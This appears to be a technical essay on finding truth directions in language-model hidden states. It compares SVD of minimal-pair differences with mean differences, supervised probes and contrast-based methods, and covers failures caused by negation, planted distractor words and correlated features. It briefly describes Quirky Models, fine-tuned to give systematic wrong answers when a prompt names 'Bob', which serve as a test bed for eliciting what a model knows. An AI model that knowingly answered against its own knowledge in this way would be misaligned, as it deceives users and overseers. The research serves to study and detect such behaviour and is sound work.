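Vicidomini used 888 pairs per relation in an earlier comparison between model families, and the results were unstable. He blames facts the model didn't know for diluting the signal, and says that going back to 60 pairs keeps each relation on facts the model is more likely to know. But a random sample of 60 contains, on average, the same share of unknown facts as the full set. In the idealised model, a smaller random sample only makes the axis worse. Selecting pairs that the language model completes correctly would address the dilution directly.

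### Coherent residuals and scattered ones

Collecting more pairs of the same quality overcomes scattered noise. At $\ell = 20$, the cosine for $v_1$ rises from 0.58 with 45 pairs to 0.87 with 250 and 0.98 with 2,000. CounterFact has more than 20,000 records.

Adding pairs does not remove a residual that lies along the same direction in many of them. If the residual has a nonzero mean, it tilts $v_1$ by the same angle however many pairs there are. If its mean is zero but it is stronger than the truth signal, adding pairs makes it more certain that $v_1$ will be the wrong direction.

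Coherent residuals also increase the error from a small sample. Suppose again that $\alpha_i = 2$, but that the residual along $u$ now averages zero over all possible pairs and has a mean square of 3. In a sample of 45 pairs, the average of $\alpha_i$ times the residual is typically about 0.5 away from zero. Since the gap between the eigenvalues is only 1, this tilts $v_1$ by about 23 degrees. With 250 pairs, the typical tilt is 12 degrees. The mean difference typically tilts by 7 degrees with 45 pairs and 3 degrees with 250.

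Wu, Sun and Yang prove a similar result for a related problem in *PCA++*. The members of each of their pairs share a signal and differ in the background, whereas the members of a minimal pair differ in truth. They show that a method that looks only for what the members share can miss the signal entirely if the background is concentrated in strong directions. They address this by requiring the extracted components to have equal variance, which stops a direction from being chosen merely because it varies a lot.

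Real hidden states are unlikely to have equal noise in every dimension. If most of the residual lies in a few hundred directions, fewer pairs are enough to average it out, but some of those directions will be stronger and more likely to replace the truth direction as the top singular vector. So with 250 pairs or more, coherent residuals are a greater risk to the SVD method than having too few pairs.

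### Reading the singular values

The singular values show how many strong directions the differences contain. If $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the rest, the pairs have one dominant difference, and replacing a few of them won't change the direction of $v_1$ much. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are close together but much larger than $\sigma_3$, the data determine a plane but not a direction within it. The general theorem of Yu and colleagues covers this case, using the gap between the second and third eigenvalues. We could then use labelled pairs to pick a direction in that plane.

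Schouten and Bloem interpret their eigenvalues in this way, although they compute them from a matrix with part of the variance subtracted. For the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the others. The eigenvalues were consistently closer in size on the datasets where the accuracy of contrast-consistent search depended on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem suggest checking the eigenvalues to see whether a set of pairs isolates a single feature.

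The percentage of the squared length that $v_1$ accounts for is harder to interpret. In the idealised model with $\ell = 20$, it is 3.7% with 45 pairs and 1.8% with 250, even though the axis is much closer to $t$ with 250. The percentage is higher with fewer pairs because the same is true of pure noise, which gives about 3.0% with 45 pairs and 0.8% with 250. The relevant measure is how far $\sigma_1$ exceeds the level expected from noise, which is only 10% with 45 pairs and 51% with 250.

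To estimate the noise level from real data, we could randomly flip the sign of each entry of $D$ and recompute the singular values. This keeps the size of every entry but destroys any direction that the rows share. Shuffling the true and false labels within pairs would not work, because it doesn't change the singular values.

The singular values cannot establish that the dominant difference is truth, because they would stay the same if we rotated all the pair differences together and $v_1$ pointed somewhere else. The ten gendered word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues also had one dominant direction, which was unrelated to truth.

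Splitting the pairs into two halves and comparing their axes has the same limitation. In the idealised model with $\ell = 20$, two halves of 125 pairs would give axes with a cosine of about 0.60, so a much lower value would suggest too few pairs. A high value would show only that the direction is reproducible, which is just as true of a coherent residual as of the truth direction.

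## When another difference takes the top singular vector

Suppose four minimal pairs give the differences (2, 3, 0), (2, −3, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (2, −3, 0). The first coordinate is truth, and every true state lies 2 further along it than its false partner. The second coordinate is some other difference between the sentences. It is larger, but points one way in half the pairs and the opposite way in the other half. Then

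$$D^{\top}D = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 36 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the top singular vector is the second axis, which has nothing to do with truth. The mean difference is (2, 0, 0), which is exactly the truth direction. Averaging cancels +3 against −3, while SVD counts both as 9.

This failure is easy to detect with labels, because nearly all rows should project onto a good truth direction with the same sign. Here, two rows have positive projections onto $v_1$ and two have negative ones. The cosine between $v_1$ and the mean difference is also zero, which is another warning sign.

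### Affirmative and negated statements

Negation causes this failure in a real model. Let $t_A$ be the truth direction for affirmative pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" minus "The Sun is a planet". Let $t_N$ be the direction for negated pairs, such as "The Sun is not a planet" minus "The Sun is not a star". Suppose that there are equally many pairs of each kind, that every difference has length one, and that the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ is $c$. Apart from a constant factor, $D^{\top}D$ is then $t_A t_A^{\top} + t_N t_N^{\top}$, and multiplying out gives

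$$(t_A t_A^{\top} + t_N t_N^{\top})(t_A + t_N) = (1 + c)(t_A + t_N)$$

$$(t_A t_A^{\top} + t_N t_N^{\top})(t_A - t_N) = (1 - c)(t_A - t_N)$$

The sum $t_A + t_N$ points from false to true for both kinds of statement, so its direction is a general truth direction, $t_G$. Along $t_P$, the direction of $t_A - t_N$, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but the order reverses for negated statements. SVD finds $t_G$ if $c$ is positive and $t_P$ if $c$ is negative.

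Vicidomini measured the cosine $c$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false. He found $c = -0.415$, which gives eigenvalues of 0.585 for the general truth direction $t_G$ and 1.415 for $t_P$, so $t_P$ would account for 71% of the squared length. When he ran the SVD on affirmative and negated pairs together, the top singular vector had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$, close to the 1 and 0 that the derivation predicts.

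A direction fitted to affirmative statements alone had an AUC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where the false statement scored higher than the true one in about 92% of comparisons. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. Vicidomini defines it as proportional to $t_A + t_N$, so on a balanced set of statements it is the mean difference. Using the labels therefore gives a direction that also works for negated statements, while SVD on the same material gives one that doesn't.

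Vicidomini calls $t_P$ the polarity direction and presents the result as a way to find polarity without labels. The name is misleading because both sentences in each of these pairs have the same polarity, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of the word "not". $t_P$ measures whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is not in Spain" both fall on its positive side, although one is true and the other false. A direction that measured only how well "Spain" goes with "Madrid" would behave the same way.

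Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already found both directions in larger models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average state of statements of that kind on the same topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They fit $t_G$ and $t_P$ by least squares, using labels for both truth and polarity. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 across both polarities.

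In that model, though, general truth was the stronger of the two. Bürger and colleagues averaged the states of true and of false statements within each topic and applied PCA to the averages. The first component had a cosine of 0.98 with $t_G$, and the second had a cosine of 0.97 with $t_P$. In their equation, $t_A = t_G + t_P$ and $t_N = t_G - t_P$, so

$$t_A \cdot t_N = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

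General truth is stronger exactly when the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is positive. An SVD of mixed pairs from LLaMA3-8B would probably have found truth. The two models differ in size and instruction tuning, and the researchers used different statements, so we can't tell which difference changed the order. Vicidomini's polarity results come from a single model.

Schouten and Bloem found the same order as Bürger and colleagues in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They wrote each statement about a city in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and used the differences between the versions in all six pairs. Their first direction separated statements by truth, the second by whether the un-negated claim was true, and the third by whether the statement contained a negation. The two versions in any pair differ in exactly two of these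 three properties, so each property differs in four of the six pairs. The order therefore can't result from varying one property more often than another.

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether two directions are enough. They found no third strong component when they added German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or". But after they removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the hidden states, a new direction could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. That direction did not transfer to other topics, which suggests that the model also has features that track truth only within one topic. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

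A user of the SVD axis could leave out negated pairs, as Vicidomini does in his main experiments. The axis then works on affirmative statements, but its scores for negated ones are likely to be backwards. TTPD, the classifier Bürger and colleagues propose, handles both kinds. It projects each state onto $t_G$ and onto a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to both projections, because the two kinds need slightly different cut-offs. TTPD is supervised, and its training statements must be labeled as true or false and as affirmative or negated.

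### Reading the state at the full stop

Where we read the hidden state can also determine which difference takes the top singular vector. When Schouten and Bloem read the state at the full stop, the top component of the pair differences was close to chance on three datasets where a later component was very accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of their nine datasets. The last column is for a method they designed to fix this problem.

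| Dataset | Top component | Best of components 2 to 5 | Difference-relative contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and countries | 51 | 97 (second) | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 |
| Number comparisons | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 61 (fifth) | 99 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 53 (fifth) | 89 |
| SNLI | 81 | 67 (second) | 87 |
| RTE | 58 | 66 (second) | 58 |
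| COPA | 49 | 65 (fifth) | 48 |

Schouten and Bloem think the top component probably fails because it follows a direction along which the hidden states vary a lot in general, and not only between the two members of a pair. Difference-relative contrast is their name for the remedy described earlier, which subtracts the variance of the states themselves and maximises what remains, $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$. Here $X$ and $Y$ are the centred scores of the two members along some direction. A second version, ratio-relative contrast, divides instead of subtracting:

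$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X - Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Both lead to eigenvector problems with exact solutions. The ratio is 2 if $Y$ is always the exact opposite of $X$, 1 if the two are unrelated, and 0 if they are always equal. It is therefore higher for a consistent direction than for an unrelated one, even if the unrelated one has a higher variance and PCA would pick it. But the ratio does not depend on how large the scores are, so with few pairs a direction with hardly any variance can reach a high ratio by chance. In these experiments, the two versions differed by at most two percentage points at the full stop.

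Vicidomini also reads the hidden state at the full stop, and his axis still reaches an AUC of 0.79 on CounterFact, so the failure does not always occur there. But the two studies use different kinds of pairs. In the review datasets, Schouten and Bloem end every text with "positive" or "negative", while the words Vicidomini swaps vary from pair to pair. Schouten and Bloem's definition of a contrast pair also covers inserted words such as "not". They also centre the hidden states, and Vicidomini does not.

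Centring can't have caused the failure on cities. It can delete the truth signal if every difference runs from false to true, but these differences must have had mixed signs. With the same pairs and the same centring, the top component was 99% accurate when Schouten and Bloem read the state at the answer word. If every difference had run from false to true, centring would have left about half the projections on each side of zero, and the accuracy would have been near 50%. The truth signal also survived centring at the full stop, where it was in the second component.

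This means a stronger direction displaced truth, as in the four-row example at the start. SVD of uncentred differences also ranks directions by their squared size, so it can fail in the same way. Vicidomini looked for additional truth signal in the second and third singular vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B and found almost none. That test would have missed the truth direction for number comparisons in LLaMA-2, which ranked fourth. Repeating the test with more components would be worthwhile on his Llama and Granite models, where a supervised probe outperforms the axis by the most.

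### A second property that changes within the pair

Relative contrast helps when a direction varies for reasons unrelated to the pairing, but not when the two members of a pair differ in something besides truth.

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is a dataset of everyday causes and effects. In one item, the premise is "The host served dinner to his guests", and the task is to choose whether "His guests were gracious" or "His guests went hungry" is the more likely effect. Difference-relative contrast was only 53% accurate on COPA at the answer word. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores, the top direction seemed to separate unpleasant events from pleasant ones. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In another example, about a man who cuts into a queue, "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored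 −2.9.

The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes (68%). So the model represents some information about which answer is right, but pleasantness is the stronger difference. Schouten and Bloem concluded that the first direction represents pleasantness only from reading selected examples, and did not test it against sentiment labels. There is much stronger evidence that the first direction doesn't represent the right answer. Without labels, we couldn't tell from the eigenvalues that we should use the second direction instead of the first.

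### Planted distractors

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added irrelevant differences on purpose. They began with a theorem about CCS. Take any yes/no property $h$ of a question, for example whether it mentions a banana, and write it as 1 or 0. Now consider a probe that outputs $p^{+} = h$ for the "Yes" version and $p^{-} = 1 - h$ for the "No" version. Its loss on every question is

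$$\left(h + (1 - h) - 1\right)^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

which is the lowest possible value. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from any other yes/no property. They also proved that any CCS probe can be converted into one with the same loss (in a symmetric form of the loss) that sorts the questions in any way we like. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute the property from the hidden states, or that training would find it. That depends on the model and the data, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

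In the first, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, two versions of each film review, one followed by "the sentiment of this example is positive" and the other by the same sentence with "negative". They then added "Banana" after the label in both versions of a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" in both versions of the rest. CRC-TPC, CCS and k-means clustering all classified sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance with them. CRC-TPC and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting points. Logistic regression trained on sentiment labels could still classify sentiment, so the hidden states still contained that information.

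A more realistic version of the experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. Each prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, before the label. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned T5 model showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have detected whether Alice's word matched the label, rather than tracking her opinion.

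A subtler experiment gives weaker evidence against using the top component. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly when the topic is a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, but CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the right one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated an experiment on the same dataset with three other models and could not reproduce the failure, because CCS was highly accurate in all three.

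Distractors can also be present when no one has added them deliberately. With Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate, especially CRC-TPC and k-means. The effect was less consistent in the T5 models. Someone without labels couldn't know which prompt to use.

### How a shared word gets into the differences

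The effect of "banana" can remain after subtraction even though the word appears in both versions of a review. Laurito and colleagues explain that a network may represent particular combinations of the label and the added word, as well as each one separately.

Let $a$ be +1 if the label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let $j$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the hidden state contains a feature equal to the product $aj$. Subtracting the "negative" version of a review from the "positive" one gives 1 − (−1) = 2 for a "Banana" review and −1 − 1 = −2 for a "Shed" review. These differences average to zero over all reviews, so centring leaves them unchanged, and they perfectly separate "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews. If they are larger than the sentiment difference, they become the top component.

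The other distractors fit the same pattern. If $j$ stands for Alice's opinion, $aj$ is +1 whenever her opinion matches the label, which is the alternative explanation Farquhar and colleagues suggest. $t_P$ carries the product of truth and polarity, $\tau p$. Polarity is the same in both sentences of a pair, so it cancels in the difference, but $\tau p$ remains because it changes sign with truth.

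Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation to remove such combinations. First, they average the two hidden states of each pair, which leaves mostly what the two texts share. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, so "Banana" reviews tend to fall into one group and "Shed" reviews into another. Finally, they centre and rescale the states within each group, handling the "positive" and "negative" versions separately. The unwanted difference is +2 for every review in the "Banana" group and −2 for every review in the "Shed" group, so centring removes it from both.

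On film reviews with added random words, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 51% to 81% with CRC-TPC and from 53% to 77% with CCS. Both remained well below the 94% reached by logistic regression with labels. The unsupervised methods also improved consistently across the six models tested.

Cluster normalisation would not solve the problem with negation. Even if it separated negated statements from affirmative ones, the truth difference would still lie along $t_N$ in the negated group and along $t_A$ in the affirmative group. Centring removes only what is constant within a group, and the product of truth and polarity varies within each group because its sign depends on the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove products that involve truth, and that it can't distinguish what a model represents as true from what the model represents a character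 as believing.

Another weakness is that their algorithm allows groups as small as five pairs. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to be correct, independently of the other pairs, centring a group of $n$ pairs removes on average $1/n$ of the squared truth signal, which is a fifth for a group of five. The loss is greater if the groups are related to the answer, for example if one group contains mostly favourable reviews.

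The method also can't be applied directly to Vicidomini's pairs. All his differences run from false to true, so centring them within a group would remove most of that group's truth signal. Someone would first have to randomize which sentence in each pair is subtracted from the other. His pairs are probably less vulnerable to the "Banana" problem, since they have no fixed label word for a distractor to combine with, but he did not test this by adding a distractor.

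### When one relation captures the axis

When a dataset contains several kinds of fact, a single kind can determine the top singular vector. Suppose a dataset has eight relations, such as mother tongue and manufacturer, with the same number of pairs in each. In seven relations, the true and false states differ by a vector of length 1, and the cosine between any two of these vectors is 0.5. In the eighth, the difference has length 2.1 and is perpendicular to the other seven.

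The seven related vectors reinforce one another, so their shared direction has an eigenvalue of 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. The eighth relation has a larger eigenvalue, 2.1² = 4.41, so the top singular vector is exactly its direction and contains no information about truth in the other seven. The mean difference is less sensitive to long differences, and its cosine with the shared direction of the seven relations is 0.93.

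Something similar happened in a Qwen model, where Vicidomini's combined axis for eight relations nearly coincided with the axis for continents (cosine 0.99). The combined axis therefore probably ranked many statements about languages backwards. In a Llama model, the combined axis for the same relations did not follow a single relation in this way. He concludes that the top direction of a mixed dataset depends on the mixture, and that the relation with the largest and most consistent differences will dominate it.

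He obtained this result with sentences that had no final full stop, so each hidden-state difference also contained the difference between two answer words. Because there are only a few continents, the same pairs of answers must have recurred many times. This alone could have made the differences for continents unusually consistent, whether or not they reflected truth. Another difference may take the top singular vector less often when the hidden state comes from a full stop.

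Mixing datasets is risky even with the full stop. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the axis had an AUC of 0.638, slightly below its 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone and far below its 0.792 on CounterFact. Vicidomini attributes this to the truth direction varying with the material. That may be right, but the AUC on the mixture also depends on comparisons between true statements from one dataset and false statements from the other. If sentences from one dataset generally score higher because of their format, its false statements can score above the other's true ones even when the direction is correct for both datasets.

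Fitting a separate axis to each relation keeps a difference other than truth from taking the top singular vector. Vicidomini provides 33 such axes for each model, along with the settings used to compute them. Scoring a state on all of them takes little compute, only 33 inner products. But we have to know which relation a new statement belongs to, or find a way to combine the 33 scores. A statement that fits none of the 33 relations has no axis, and the axes for relations the model has learned poorly are unreliable.

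### Adding requirements to the objective

Another option is to require more of the direction than a large difference. EleutherAI, an AI research group, developed a method called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It adds four matrices together and takes the top eigenvector of the sum:

$$A = \alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cov}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}$$

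The first term favours directions along which scores vary a lot. The second penalises directions that give different scores to paraphrases of the same statement. The third favours opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and the last uses labels to favour a large gap between the average hidden states of true and false statements. CRC-TPC is the special case with equal weights on the first term (variance) and the third (negative covariance) and none on the others. Using only the last term gives the mean difference.

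The paraphrase term should in principle reject directions that depend on wording. To test the method, the team used Quirky Models, a benchmark of models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". They fitted directions to easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. Averaged over layers, the best settings had an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mean difference and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. The team described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. (They also noted that the pairs they used for fitting were unlike the text on which the models had been fine-tuned.)

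Difference-relative contrast keeps only the negative covariance and discards the variance, but EleutherAI found that, across all layers, the negative covariance term made results worse and the variance term was important. Schouten and Bloem tested their directions on the kind of data they had fitted them to, while EleutherAI tested whether directions carried over to harder questions and to prompts where the model gives wrong answers. An objective that finds the right direction within one dataset may not find the one that generalises best.

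More recent work has not found a general solution. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used datasets designed around three realistic difficulties to test existing methods for tasks that people cannot supervise. Ensembles, and combinations of unsupervised methods with methods trained on easier questions, sometimes did better, but no technique performed reliably on all three difficulties.

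## Why a supervised probe can choose a different direction

Even when the SVD axis is exactly the truth direction, a logistic probe fitted to the same hidden states can reach a higher AUC, because "truth direction" can mean two things. It can mean the direction from a false statement's hidden state to that of its true partner, or the direction perpendicular to the plane that best separates true statements from false ones.

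Schouten and Bloem call the shift $t$ and the perpendicular, or normal, $n$. SVD and the mean difference both estimate $t$. The normal $n$ only has to put the true sentence of each pair above some cut-off $b$ and the false one below it:

$$n \cdot h_i^{T} > b > n \cdot h_i^{F}$$

Logistic regression estimates $n$ because its loss depends only on how well it classifies the statements. Schouten and Bloem point out that researchers treat a direction as a normal when they measure its accuracy, and as a shift when they add it to a hidden state to change the model's output.

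### An example with one truth dimension

Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, and pair $i$ has the state $c_i + (1, 0)$ for its true sentence and $c_i - (1, 0)$ for its false one. The topic part $c_i$ is normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.6 between the two coordinates. Both sentences in a pair share $c_i$, so topic alone does not indicate which one is true.

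Every pair difference is (2, 0), so the SVD axis is (1, 0), which is exactly $t$. If we compare a true statement with a false one from another pair, the true one scores 2 higher on average, and the two topics contribute a variance of 1 each. The AUC is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.921$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

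Scoring the statements along (1, −0.6) instead keeps the average gap at 2, because the second coordinate has the same average for true and false statements. But the variance within each group falls from 1 to 1 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which raises the AUC to about 0.961, the highest any direction can achieve.

The second coordinate helps because it indicates how far the topic has moved the first one. Two pairs illustrate this, with topic parts (1.5, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5):

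| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair A, true | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Pair A, false | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Pair B, true | (0, −1.5) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pair B, false | (−2, −1.5) | −2 | −1.1 |

The false statement of pair A scores above the true statement of pair B along (1, 0), whereas both true statements score above both false ones along the probe's direction, (1, −0.6). The gap within each pair is 2 along both directions, so the probe's direction is better only for comparing statements from different pairs.

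A coordinate that improves a prediction without being related to the label, like the second one here, is called a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses the same set-up for any correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the best direction is proportional to $(1, -c\,s_1/s_2)$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which the first coordinate is signal plus disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, although the second coordinate contains none of it.

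*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. If we reduce the second coordinate's standard deviation to 0.1 in our example and keep the correlation at 0.6, the best direction becomes (1, −6), which is 81 degrees from $t$. The AUCs are still 0.961 for the best direction and 0.921 for the SVD axis. A low cosine between a probe's direction and the SVD axis therefore doesn't prove that one of them has missed the truth direction.

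### Linear discriminant analysis

Write $\theta$ for the mean difference and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the states within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same $\Sigma$, the AUC along any direction $w$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \theta}{\sqrt{2\, w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

The numerator is the gap between the two averages, and the denominator measures the spread. The direction that maximises the ratio is

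$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\theta$$

This is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936. In the example, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ is (3.125, −1.875), which is proportional to (1, −0.6).

Logistic regression leads to the same direction. For two equally common groups of this kind, the logarithm of the odds that a statement with state $h$ is true is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar\mu)$$

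where $\bar\mu$ is the midpoint between the two means. Since logistic regression fits log-odds that are linear in $h$, with unlimited data it finds these weights.

Marks and Tegmark prove this by whitening the states, which means multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that they vary equally in every direction within each group. In our example, whitening moves the two means to about (1.19, −0.40) and (−1.19, 0.40), which are 2.5 apart. The shift between them is now also the best separating normal. The second coordinate still has a non-zero weight, so whitening doesn't remove the suppressor. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) applies several whitening methods to similar two-coordinate data and finds that only one of them, partial regression, removes the suppressor's influence on the best classifier.

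Without whitening, $n$ and $t$ coincide exactly when $\Sigma t$ is a multiple of $t$, which means that variation along $t$ within each group is uncorrelated with variation along every perpendicular direction. Real hidden states are unlikely to meet this condition. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, the features can't all be perpendicular. A feature that isn't perpendicular to $t$ can tilt $n$ away from $t$ when it varies from statement to statement, even if it is unrelated to truth.

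Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness of logistic regression as a way to find the direction along which a model represents truth. They recommend the mean difference, which doesn't tilt to avoid interference from other features. For classifying new statements from the training dataset, they use the corrected version, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, because there the tilt is useful. On other datasets, they use $\theta$ itself. It generalised less well than logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but about as well as either in the two larger models. (It also usually changed the larger models' answers more when they used it to alter hidden states.)

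### What a higher AUC says about dimensions

Vicidomini interprets the AUC gap between the probe and the SVD axis as a measure of "the truth information a single axis structurally cannot return". He reasons that a full probe can combine directions, while the axis is only one direction.

A linear probe also uses a single direction, its weight vector, and scoring statements along that direction gives exactly the same AUC as the probe. The AUC gap between the probe and the SVD direction therefore measures how much better the probe's direction separates true statements from false ones. In the example, truth has just one dimension, and the probe's AUC is still 0.04 higher.

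This mechanism could also produce gaps as large as those Vicidomini measured. The gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B on CounterFact is 0.062. In the idealised model, a gap of this size would appear if the score along $t$ had a correlation of about 0.64 with its best prediction from the other dimensions. With more than 1,500 other dimensions, many weak correlations could combine to produce this. A correlation of 0.05 with each of 160 mutually uncorrelated directions would be enough, since 160 × 0.05² = 0.4, which is about 0.64².

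That calculation doesn't rule out further truth dimensions in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If different facts have different truth directions, labels may help the probe find a better compromise between them, which would also produce a gap. We can't determine which explanation is right from the AUCs alone.

Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states and checking whether truth is still readable can also mislead. In the example, removing (1, −0.6) leaves a direction with an AUC of 0.72, which could look like a second truth dimension. Removing (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference, leaves only the second coordinate, whose AUC is 0.5. Marks and Tegmark explain this difference by citing a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which shows that if two groups have the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant. Projecting out the mean difference makes the means equal, so it removes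 everything a linear probe could use.

The theorem holds for one set of statements at a time, so removing the mean difference of a mixture of topics can leave a mean difference within a single topic. This is why Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing two directions fitted to several topics. The pair differences give stronger evidence for a second dimension if, for instance, they point in different directions for affirmative and negated statements.

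### Correcting the SVD axis without labels

The correction $\Sigma^{-1}$ seems to need labels, because $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the true and false groups. But the total covariance of all the states, which needs no labels, gives the same direction. For equally many true and false statements with means at $\pm t$ around their midpoint, the total covariance is $\Sigma + t t^{\top}$, and

$$(\Sigma + t t^{\top})\,\Sigma^{-1}t = (1 + t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}t)\,t$$

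so $(\Sigma + t t^{\top})^{-1}t$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}t$. In the example, the total covariance has rows (2, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), and multiplying its inverse by the SVD axis gives (1, −0.6) up to scale. Once we know $t$, we can therefore find the best separating direction from unlabelled statements.

Ratio-relative contrast, one of Schouten and Bloem's two methods, does this implicitly. In the idealised example, the direction with the highest ratio is exactly (1, −0.6). Difference-relative contrast gives about (1, −0.47), which lies between $t$ and $n$ and has an AUC of 0.959. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find $t$ from the differences within pairs and $n$ from the sums. But both calculations gave the same directions in reverse order, so their methods can't return $t$ and $n$ separately.

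Applying the correction to Vicidomini's axis would help explain the gaps between its AUC and the probe's. If the correction nearly closed them, correlated variation would be enough to account for them. The correction mainly requires enough statements to estimate the covariance, and CounterFact could provide more than 40,000.

### What the probe pays for the higher score

Minimal pairs already come with the labels a probe needs, but overfitting is harder to avoid. The covariance matrix of 1,536 coordinates has about 1.18 million separate entries, and Vicidomini's probe for CounterFact trains on only 400 statements at a time. His 14 models have between 896 and 3,072 dimensions, always more than the number of training statements. The training states don't vary in many directions, so the data don't determine how the probe should treat new statements whose states vary in those directions.

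When a hyperplane can separate the training statements perfectly, as is almost certain here, logistic regression without a penalty moves towards the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane that lies as far as possible from the nearest statements on both sides. This can depend on accidents of the sample. Vicidomini's penalty on the probe's weights limits the problem. When all the weights are close to zero, every statement has a predicted probability of about 0.5, and the fitting step pulls $w$ in the direction

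$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) h_i = \frac{N}{4}\,(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

for $N$ statements, half of them true. A very strong penalty therefore keeps the probe's direction close to the mean difference, and a weaker one lets it tilt further.

A partial tilt can capture most of the benefit. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ in the example, a standard way to stabilise linear discriminant analysis, gives the direction (1, −0.3) and an AUC of 0.951. That is about three quarters of the possible gain. It also limits the loss if the topics in new statements vary differently:

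| Direction | AUC with topic correlation 0.6 | AUC with topic correlation 0 | AUC with topic correlation −0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVD axis, (1, 0) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Partial tilt, (1, −0.3) | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.880 |
| Full tilt, (1, −0.6) | 0.961 | 0.887 | 0.837 |

Overfitting to the training sample lowers the probe's AUC on held-out pairs. That AUC can't measure how well the probe would work on different topics, because the held-out pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs.

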